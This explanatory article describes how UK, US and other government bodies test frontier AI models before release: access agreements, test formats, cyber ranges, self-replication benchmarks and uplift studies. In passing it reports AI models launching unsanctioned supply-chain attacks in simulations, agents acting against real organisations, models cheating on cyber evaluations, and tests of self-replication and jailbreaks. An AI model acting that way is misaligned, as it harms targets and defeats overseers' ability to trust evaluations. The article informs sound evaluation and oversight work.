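# How governments test frontier AI models, and what the tests change

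## The public bodies that test frontier AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model can lose that status within a year. Since 2023, several governments have built technical teams to test these models, often before the developers release them. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

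These teams run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can stop it from doing. An evaluation may be a set of exam questions with an answer key, a simulated computer network for the model to break into, or several days of specialists trying to persuade the model to do things it normally refuses to do.

### Three questions a test can ask

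Tests can examine a model's capabilities, its tendencies or its safeguards, and a result for one is a poor guide to the others. For attacks on a company's network, the capability question is whether the model could carry one out, given the tools. The tendency question is whether it would start one that nobody had asked for. The safeguards question is whether its trained refusals and the filters around it would stop it from helping a criminal who asked.

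The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of its posts, includes tests of capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. Early in 2026 the institute measured capability by testing seven language models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where testers can watch a multi-step attack unfold. In September it reported a tendency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. To test safeguards, the institute developed an automated technique, published in February, that worked against the best-defended systems and produces universal jailbreaks, meaning inputs that defeat a model's defences across many different requests.

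The distinction matters when someone has to act on a test result. A model that can help design a pathogen may pose little danger to the public while its safeguards hold, but much more if somebody steals or publishes its trained parameters, because anyone who has them can retrain the model not to refuse. Safeguards against malicious users also do not stop a model from misbehaving on its own. A report that a model "passed" a government test therefore means little unless the reader knows what the test examined.

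A model that breaks into the simulated network has shown that it can, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, because the testers may not have found the prompts and tools that would have brought it out. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for its institute, acknowledged that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or give assurance that its safeguards work, and said that the institute would therefore not designate any system as "safe".

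### Why governments test for themselves

Less than a week before the first global AI safety summit, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, told the Royal Society that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He said that these organisations were also competing to build the best models fastest and did not always understand what their models might become capable of, so the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

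That is a good argument for an independent tester, but the tester could be a university, a non-profit or a commercial auditor rather than a government. The founding paper added that developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, that most evaluation of the strongest systems took place inside the top companies, and that outsiders could not verify the results. These are further reasons for independent testing, but they don't show that a government has to do it.

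Sunak's second argument was that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. To judge whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon, an examiner has to know which steps defeat most people who try, and much of that knowledge is secret. A good test of it would itself be sensitive. The UK government made this point by citing access to "very sensitive knowledge", which private evaluators do not have. The argument is strong for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and for the most serious cyber attacks. It is weaker for bias, or for a chatbot's effect on lonely users, where the relevant expertise is mostly public.

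A third motive was political. Sunak did not want to "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Testing let the state act on AI and learn about it while putting off the question of rules. Most of the bodies created later also have technical staff who examine models but little or no authority to act on what they find.

### Bletchley, and the move from safety to security

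The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *UK AI Safety Summit* (Hughes, 2023) reports that 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risk on the first day. A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) lists the participants as the European Union, ten countries (China not among them), and the main Western developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

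How much they agreed to differs between two summit documents. In the chair's summary of the whole summit, the UK government (2023) described an agreement to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The session's own text is weaker: governments recognise a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations happen and plan to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". The text leaves developers responsible for devising and conducting safety tests, and does not oblige companies to hand over their models.

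The UK moved first, building on the Frontier AI Taskforce it had set up earlier in 2023. On the day of the testing session, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a House of Lords committee that the taskforce was becoming a more permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). That same week, the White House announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST, following President Biden's executive order on AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. By February 2024 the UK institute had begun testing models before release. In April the two institutes signed an agreement to test models jointly, and by the end of the year they had examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and OpenAI's o1.

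On 14 February 2025, in a speech in Munich, technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team there on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw a significant change of approach. But Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

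When the AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, it dropped biased outputs and systemic discrimination, which its founding paper had listed under societal impacts, one of four priorities for evaluation. It still works on safety in the sense most AI researchers give the word, including the risk of losing control of AI systems. Its listed research areas include whether models behave as intended, how people can oversee models that do not, and whether models could copy themselves or evade control. It also still studies how AI systems influence people's views.

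The American change was more substantial. On 3 June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre, CAISI. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, read the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The centre's mandate, as set out on NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, fits this reading fairly well. The centre is to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, compares American systems with those of adversaries, and looks for backdoors in foreign models. It is also supposed to guard American companies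 against burdensome regulation abroad, which is an unusual task for a testing laboratory. The mandate does not list loss of control, which is a separate area of the British programme, although the centre has since published on models that cheat in evaluations and on how to respond to incidents during training and testing.

The American testing centre got its third name because the Trump administration changed its term for AI. On 29 September 2026 it issued an order on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The term here covers AI in general, whereas "superintelligence" is also used for AI far beyond human ability. Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, described NASA staff hurrying to replace the old phrase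 with the new one. NIST last revised its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, the day after the order. The testing centre had its new name by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The centre's tasks barely changed. The opening items of the June 2025 list, which the innovation-policy group SSTI quoted at the time, reappear almost word for word on the CAISSI page with "SI" in place of "AI".

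### Evaluators, standards bodies and regulators

Most of these bodies are not regulators, though news reports often call them regulators or watchdogs. An evaluator measures a product and reports the results. A standards body writes guidance on how to build or measure a product well, which companies may ignore unless a law or contract makes it binding. A regulator can require things of a company and penalise it for refusing.

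ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) makes a comparison with American cars. A single agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. Neither Britain nor the United States has one agency that does all three jobs for frontier AI.

AISI is an evaluator and research organisation within a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its founding paper states that it is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. CAISI is the testing centre of NIST, a standards body. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and drafts guidance, but it cannot compel a developer to do anything. One current draft, which NIST has put out for comment until February 2027, covers how to measure uplift, or how much better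 people do a task with a model than without it.

CAISI's mandate also limits it to leading *unclassified* evaluations, which is in tension with the argument that states must test because only they hold the secrets. In 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and codebreaking service, was given a role in classified testing. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published on 2 June, directed the NSA and other departments to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models cross a threshold and become "covered frontier models". The term is much narrower than "frontier model" in ordinary use because it depends only on cyber capability, so a model could lead the world in biology and fall outside it. The order lets developers choose whether to take part, and states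 that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing.

In the European Union, by contrast, the body that can test models is a regulator. The European Commission set up the AI Office within its own organization in 2024. The office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and has the legal power to evaluate those models.

The other national institutes are closer to the British pattern, and most are small:

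- Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. It has put much of its effort into guides on how to evaluate and attack-test AI systems.
- Singapore gave the role in 2024 to an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University.
- South Korea's institute, launched in November 2024, belongs to a government-funded laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute.
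- Canada launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute the same month, within its industry department, and leans on outside researchers for much of the science. Its initials are also CAISI, which has caused some confusion.
- Australia came later, announcing an institute in November 2025. By May 2026 it had an agreement with AISI to share research findings and work together on evaluation practice.

None of the five is a regulator. They meet the British, American and European bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was founded in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and has since been renamed.

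China is outside that network and has no close equivalent of AISI. The nearest is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of universities, state-backed laboratories and policy institutes that appeared in February 2025 and represents Chinese AI safety research internationally. A regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, handles compulsory checks and requires security assessments of many public chatbots before launch. These assessments have dealt largely with what a chatbot may say, and much less with whether the underlying model could break into a computer network.

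## How government testers get access to unreleased models

Neither AISI nor the American centre can compel a developer to cooperate, so their pre-release tests start with an agreement that the company can refuse.

### The agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By that date CAISI had completed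 more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased.

*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that the administration did not disclose the details of the May agreements, so outsiders can't tell how early a company has to provide a model or whether it can withdraw it during a test. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

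Britain has published one of its agreements, signed by AISI's parent ministry, DSIT. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company gives AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The memorandum doesn't define that phrase, set a minimum testing period, or specify which versions of a model AISI will get. It runs for 36 months and is voluntary and not legally binding.

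Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that AISI had been testing Google DeepMind's most capable models since November 2023. In December 2025 the two also became research partners, sharing data and ideas on topics such as how to monitor a model's reasoning. Fortune (2025) asked whether AISI could stay objective about a partner's models. William Isaac of Google DeepMind did not answer directly, but said that the research arrangement was separate from the company's other dealings with AISI and that no money changed hands. That addresses only part of the concern, because an institute that needs a company's goodwill to see its next model has a reason to stay on friendly terms even if neither is paid.

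Microsoft signed agreements with the US and UK governments in May 2026. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work with CAISI on adversarial testing methods, including shared datasets. The company's work with AISI covers high-risk capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes the same scope but doesn't give the terms of access.

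Even when a company and an institute both agree to testing, access may depend on the company's home government. In 2026, the Trump administration asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release, then reversed its position in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

### What the developer hands over

When the public version of a model refuses a dangerous request, testers can't tell from the refusal whether the model could have answered. To find out, they ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

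*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, testers can send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internals and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. White-box access opens up the internals fully. These labels are useful but can mislead. Prompting a helpful-only model counts as black-box access, and so does prompting a fully guarded one, although the difference matters a great deal to a government worried about weapons.

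| What testers get | What they can find out | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How the released product treats ordinary users | Whether a failure reflects inability or a refusal; anything in time to affect the release |
| Versions with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
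| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working on a problem | Whether it refused, got confused or seemed to hold back | Whether the text reflects what actually produced the answer |
| Output probabilities and fine-tuning | More precise estimates of performance, and abilities that extra training brings out | What is going on inside the model in any detail |
| Internal documents | Where the developer's own tests were thin, and where to aim new ones | Whether the documents are accurate, unless testers can repeat the work |
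| Weights (the trained parameters) and full internal activity | Abilities and hidden behaviour that prompting alone missed | What users will manage later with better tools |

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) described what the institute needed for good tests. It wanted a helpful-only model alongside the version meant for release, and the ability to fine-tune models and switch safeguards on and off. It also wanted regular conversations with the company's engineers and the results of the company's own evaluations.

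By September 2025, AISI had much of this access from two companies, at least for testing safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists helpful-only models, prototypes of the company's safeguards and its internal policy on biological misuse. OpenAI also let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for abuse, and turned off some protections during testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes access to model versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, documents on how the safeguards work, and live scores from the filters that check for harmful content. Neither company listed access to fine-tuning or model weights. In the United States, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST.

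This kind of help affects how to interpret the results. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers can't read its monitors' reasoning and would face account bans, so some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for them to reproduce. For the same reason, if testers with these advantages fail to break the safeguards, that is far more reassuring than a failed attempt through the public interface.

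The version a company supplies can also limit what testers can examine. The joint British and American test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024 covered biology, cyber attacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. The two institutes' test of o1 shortly afterwards did not cover safeguards. The early version they received lacked some of the protections planned for release, so attacking its safeguards would have revealed little about the public product. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that this version also had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but cautioned that a version better tuned for tools might have scored higher.

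### Where testing takes place, and who takes part

In both joint tests, the institutes' software repeatedly sent the model a prompt, turned its reply into a computer command, ran the command in an isolated environment and sent back the result. The model can stay on the developer's servers during a test like this, with only text passing back and forth. Testers can also run many white-box tools through a controlled interface, or work on the company's premises, so even white-box tests don't require the developer to send the weights to the government.

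Remote testing protects the company's secrets better than the government's, because testers must send every question to the developer's servers. A company that kept the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident. AISI therefore wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests.

A promise not to keep logs is hardly enough to protect test questions built on classified knowledge, and the 2026 CAISI agreements allow testing in classified environments. In March 2026, CAISI also began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). One candidate is the secure enclave, a sealed area of computer hardware where testers can run a private test on a private model without either side seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues think such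 tools need to become more efficient and less cumbersome before testers can rely on them at scale.

CAISI gets much of its specialist knowledge from other agencies, through a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). TRAINS dates from November 2024, although *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* described it as new in 2026. The group draws on the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Evaluators from across government can take part in the tests and give feedback through it.

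In the o1 test, for example, outside experts made judgements that automatic scoring can't. Cyber specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's attempts at hacking challenges. They assessed how difficult and realistic the challenges were, and what the model's strengths and weaknesses might mean for real attacks.

### What fits in a few days

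AISI's October 2024 paper also explained how long its tests take:

- Automated tests, in which software puts questions or tasks to the model and scores the results, need a few days. With quality checks and a report, the whole process takes one to two weeks.
- Tests with manual work need one to two weeks. Staff tailor prompts and tools to the model, develop new attacks and bring in some experts to probe it.
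- The deepest tests can take several weeks. They include full expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out harmful behaviour, and uplift studies.

A worrying result in a quick test was meant to trigger a slower one, which only works if there are weeks left before release. In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. By AISI's own figures, that is long enough for automated tests but too short for a standard manual assessment, let alone an uplift study. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

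A rushed test can err in either direction, but underestimating a model is the greater danger because testers have no time to fix a broken tool or a confusing prompt. In the o1 test, staff ran the full set of evaluations, found remaining faults, went back to their practice tasks to reduce them, and ran everything again. A team with three days might have had to report the first scores. Even with the extra round, the institutes expected users to find techniques that the testers had missed.

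AISI designs and approves its experiments and drafts the form of the report before the model arrives. This saves time on known risks but helps little when a model does something nobody planned for.

Testers can also start earlier, on a "proxy" model similar to the one the company will release. AISI was considering this in 2024 but had not settled on a definition of "similar". A model can change a lot in its last month of development, so testers may have to choose between having more time and testing the version that will be released.

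OpenAI and AISI avoided some of this problem in 2025 by not tying their work to a single launch. AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards from May onwards, through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the teams met roughly once a week. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work like this can achieve more than a one-off test before release. That is convincing for safeguards, which a company can repair at any time, but less so for dangerous capabilities, because a finding that should have stopped a release is not much use afterwards.

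### Who sees the findings, and what stays secret

The developer usually learns the results before the public does. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, and published the report four weeks later. They did the same for OpenAI with o1. This lets a company fix a problem before anyone can exploit it, but the people who learn of a bad result in time to act on it may be those with the most to lose from a delay. More people inside government can also learn the results. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the American centre, now CAISSI, were reporting informally to a White House office.

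Government testers don't publish all their findings. In their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) included the US institute's biology results, which came from a public set of multiple-choice questions, but withheld the UK institute's. The UK's AI Security Institute says it can't release everything because its results often contain sensitive material.

AISI also keeps some information from developers. It wants to tell a company enough to trust a result and fix the problem, without revealing its full testing method. In 2024 it was still working out how to share findings that touched on national security. Inside the institute, only people on a named list can see sensitive material, and each main AI company and each pre-deployment exercise has a code name.

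### Why developers limit access

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving testers access. A tester who can see output probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, and a dishonest one could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyber attack. People who test for several companies can also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adds the risks of stolen login details and of access that stays open after a test has ended. The study, which Google supported, covers private evaluators and excludes governments, but much of it applies to governments too. An institute with access to several companies' unreleased models is an obvious target for foreign spies.

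Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already let outsiders examine valuable secrets. Companies can give testers temporary accounts, record what they do, limit them to what the job requires, and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. AISI also regularly tries to break into its own systems. These measures address the fear of leaks well, particularly when the weights stay with the developer.

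Charnock and colleagues are less persuasive when they suggest that, because companies already volunteer for outside tests, the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks. Volunteering suggests that companies find the present level of access worthwhile, but they might still judge that deeper access would not be.

The objection that testing delays releases is harder to answer. Longer tests take up staff time and can hold back a release while competitors launch theirs. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argued that compulsory testing before release would put American developers at a disadvantage against foreign ones. The argument is weak against a week of voluntary tests, but a month of testing could hurt a company in close competition. Developers can reduce the delay by giving testers an earlier version while training and product work continue, provided the testers also get enough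 time with the final model to check what has changed.

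## How tests of dangerous capabilities are designed

Test designers have to turn a reasonable but broad fear, such as "AI could help criminals attack companies", into specific tasks on which they can score a model. To do this, they have to decide who the attacker is, what the attacker wants, and which parts of the attack are hard enough that a model's help would make a difference.

### From a worry to a task

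To test whether a criminal could use a model to take over a company's computer network, the designer starts by listing what an intruder has to do: explore the network, find a weakness, exploit it, steal passwords, move to other machines and take control. Several of these steps make good test tasks. For example, the designer can build a machine with a known flaw, hide a short string of text where only someone who has exploited the flaw can read it, and tell the model to retrieve the string. A simple program can then check the answer.

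The most useful tasks cover the steps where most attackers get stuck. If a beginner can already do a step by following a free tutorial, a model that can also do it adds little to the danger. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes tests for self-replication, the risk that a model might copy itself to other computers without being asked. AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, splits this into obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model over, and keeping it running there. On 11 simplified tasks from these stages, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models had passed 60%.

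But those models did best at the early stages, such as getting money and buying computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. A 60% average doesn't mean a 60% chance of self-replicating, because a model that always fails at one necessary stage can't self-replicate at all.

The designer also needs to know how people do on the same tasks, and the choice of people changes what the result means. Comparing the model with experts shows how much of their knowledge it can supply. To measure how much the model adds to what amateurs could already do with search engines, textbooks and videos, the designer has to instead compare amateurs who have the model with amateurs who have only the internet.

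The designer should also decide, before seeing any results, what score would matter. That depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker. Suppose a model completes an attack in 3 attempts out of 10. If attempts are easy to repeat, independent and unnoticed, five of them give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). If the first failure alerts the victim, the attacker may get only one attempt, and the chance stays at 30%. In a laboratory, a failure can waste weeks of work.

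AISI assesses models partly against risk thresholds that developers set for themselves, which gives developers a large say in what counts as dangerous. The NSA's cyber threshold is the government's own, but it is classified, so outsiders can't judge whether it is sensible.

### What each format can measure

The cheapest format is a set of exam questions. AISI has two private sets, one for chemistry and one for biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Testers can put the same questions to every new model and compare the results over years. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is draft guidance for automated tests like these, on which CAISI asked for comments by the end of March 2026. According to the draft, as ExecutiveGov reported, automated tests work best when the tasks are structured,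 verifiable and stable over time, and less well when a test is subjective, keeps changing or involves people. A question set can therefore cover only part of the risk from a would-be attacker in a laboratory, because the attacker is a person whose problems change from day to day.

In AISI's "long-form tasks", the model writes complete instructions for a laboratory procedure, and AI graders score them from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. AISI then tested some of the instructions in a real laboratory to see whether the scores matched what worked. This check matters because without it, the scores would only be one AI system's rating of another's writing.

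In an agent task, such as those in the joint tests of 2024, software called a scaffold connects the model to tools such as a command line or a web browser so that it can act. This can reveal abilities that a written answer can't, such as noticing a mistake and trying something else. But agent tasks are not fully realistic, because designers simplify them to make them safe, repeatable and easy to check. RepliBench, for instance, includes a task on passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI warns that a model that succeeds on the simplified version might not succeed at the real task.

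A cyber range is an agent task that spans a whole network. Testing each step as a separate task can make a model look more capable than it is, because small failure rates compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 32 steps in a row only 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% per step, it would do so 72% of the time. These figures leave out retries. In real attempts, a model can often go back and try a failed step again, and a range tests whether it can do that.

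Ranges have their own drawback, which is that a tester rarely has many of them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, relied on two, so the results could owe a good deal to the quirks of particular networks. Later that year, the AI Security Institute ran seven models on an existing range and a new one, 122 runs in all, to compare the two. (The exercise is better known for the agents' unsanctioned actions against real organisations.)

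All of these formats test the model alone, whereas an uplift study compares how people perform with and without a model. Uplift studies are slow and expensive, but they come closest to measuring what a model would add to a malicious person's abilities.

### AISI's cyber tests, and the results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023 and has had to keep making its tests harder. It first questioned models in a chat window, then gave them "capture-the-flag" challenges (the hidden-string puzzles described above), and then built ranges. It sorts the challenges into four levels, from tasks that need no cyber expertise to tasks that usually need more than ten years of experience. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the tasks at the second-lowest level, called apprentice. Two years later, the best models completed half of them, according to the *Frontier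 AI Trends Report*.

Models improved faster on the expert-level cyber tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The better-known result came from The Last Ones, a range that simulates a corporate network. An attacker can take over the network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

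Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three attempts, so given the overall average, its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps. That is only a little further than Opus 4.6 typically got. The larger change was that some attempts now succeeded, which matters much more to an attacker than a few extra steps.

Mythos Preview failed on the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack such equipment, because it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers and never reached the rest. In long tests generally, a model that is stuck on one step can't show what it can do on the next. For a different range, in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI dealt with this problem by testing stages of the attack separately. Models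 were getting better at the first stage but still rarely completed the second or third.

By May 2026, AISI had received a later saved version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview. AISI reported that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. These numbers are too small to rank the models, since the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower completions are harder to attribute to luck, because even one success shows that the model can do it. A model's abilities can also change noticeably while its name stays the same, which is a more awkward problem for anyone who relies on tests before release.

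Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence after sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. Anthropic had thought the model dangerous enough to justify an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a fair objection to the idea that Mythos Preview was unique, and AISI's results for the first version of Mythos Preview fit that objection well. But it is a poor argument that the abilities are harmless, because there is more to worry about if two companies have a model that can take over a small network than if only one does.

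### How fast the time horizon of cyber tasks grows

A range result shows what one model can do on one network. To track progress over time, AISI uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take.

The method starts with AISI's "narrow" suite of self-contained cyber tasks. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of these and used experts' estimates for the others. It then runs a model on all of them and uses its successes and failures to estimate its horizon, which is how long a task can be, in expert time, before the model's success rate drops below a chosen level, here 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning AISI expected it to succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

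AISI then fits an exponential curve through the horizons of the best models at each date:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated d at 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Shortening the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 increases the horizon's growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to nearly sixfold.

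Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. In May, AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The February estimate seems fairly robust for the models it covers. Leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that estimates time horizons for software work, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. The two organisations use different tasks, so their agreement lends the estimate some support, although they test many of the same models and AISI borrowed its method from METR.

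The horizons of the newest models are much less certain, because the test has few tasks that are hard enough for them. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process. When a model solves nearly every task, the results can't show how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail. AISI also has few human timings for those six tasks, so their stated lengths are uncertain too.

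The horizons look so short because AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task, compared with up to 100 million on its ranges. AISI uses this cap to keep results comparable over the years. Without it, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon therefore doesn't show the longest job it could do for an attacker who allowed it more tokens. The cap may also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Cheating, however, may make models look more capable than they are, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

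### Chemistry and biology: better than experts at what?

In chemistry and biology, most of AISI's published results compare models with experts, and the models score much higher. The experts, who had doctorates or similar experience, scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. By 2025, the best model scored up to 60% higher than the biology experts in relative terms, or about 61%, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

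Experts scored 44% on questions about fixing experiments that had gone wrong, and the best models scored almost 90% higher. In mid-2025, the models also overtook experts on questions with photographs, such as a picture of a dish of bacteria that a novice might need help to interpret.

These results are striking, but they come from written questions designed to be difficult. Some of the experts the models outscored had qualified through work such as several years in biosecurity policy, and may never have been especially good at lab work. A scientist who scores 38% on a broad exam may also be excellent in their own narrow field.

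The bigger omission from written tests is practical work. Much of what laboratory scientists know is tacit, meaning they learn it by doing and find it hard to put into words. For example, they know how to handle delicate material and can tell when something looks slightly wrong. A written test can't measure whether a person could follow the model's advice, even if the advice is excellent. Models also had trouble with some longer tasks done on a computer. In one genetic design task, they could find the necessary components but struggled to put them together in the right order.

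AISI also tested people, and found that non-experts who used a model to write instructions for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible ones (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group that had only the internet. This doesn't mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the AI group would have, a bit less than three times the rate. That is still a large effect, but it applies to writing instructions, not to carrying them out.

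AISI also reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This is limited evidence that the model improved their chances, because AISI gave no success rate for novices without a model, and the people who used it most may have been the most determined.

### Uplift studies as experiments

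An uplift study deals with this problem as a drug trial does. Researchers recruit people, randomly assign them to a group with AI or a control group without it, give both groups the same job and compare the results. Random assignment should put similar numbers of determined people in each group. The control group keeps the internet because a real attacker would have it. Researchers need to measure performance on a task that is safe enough to do but similar enough to the dangerous activity to be informative.

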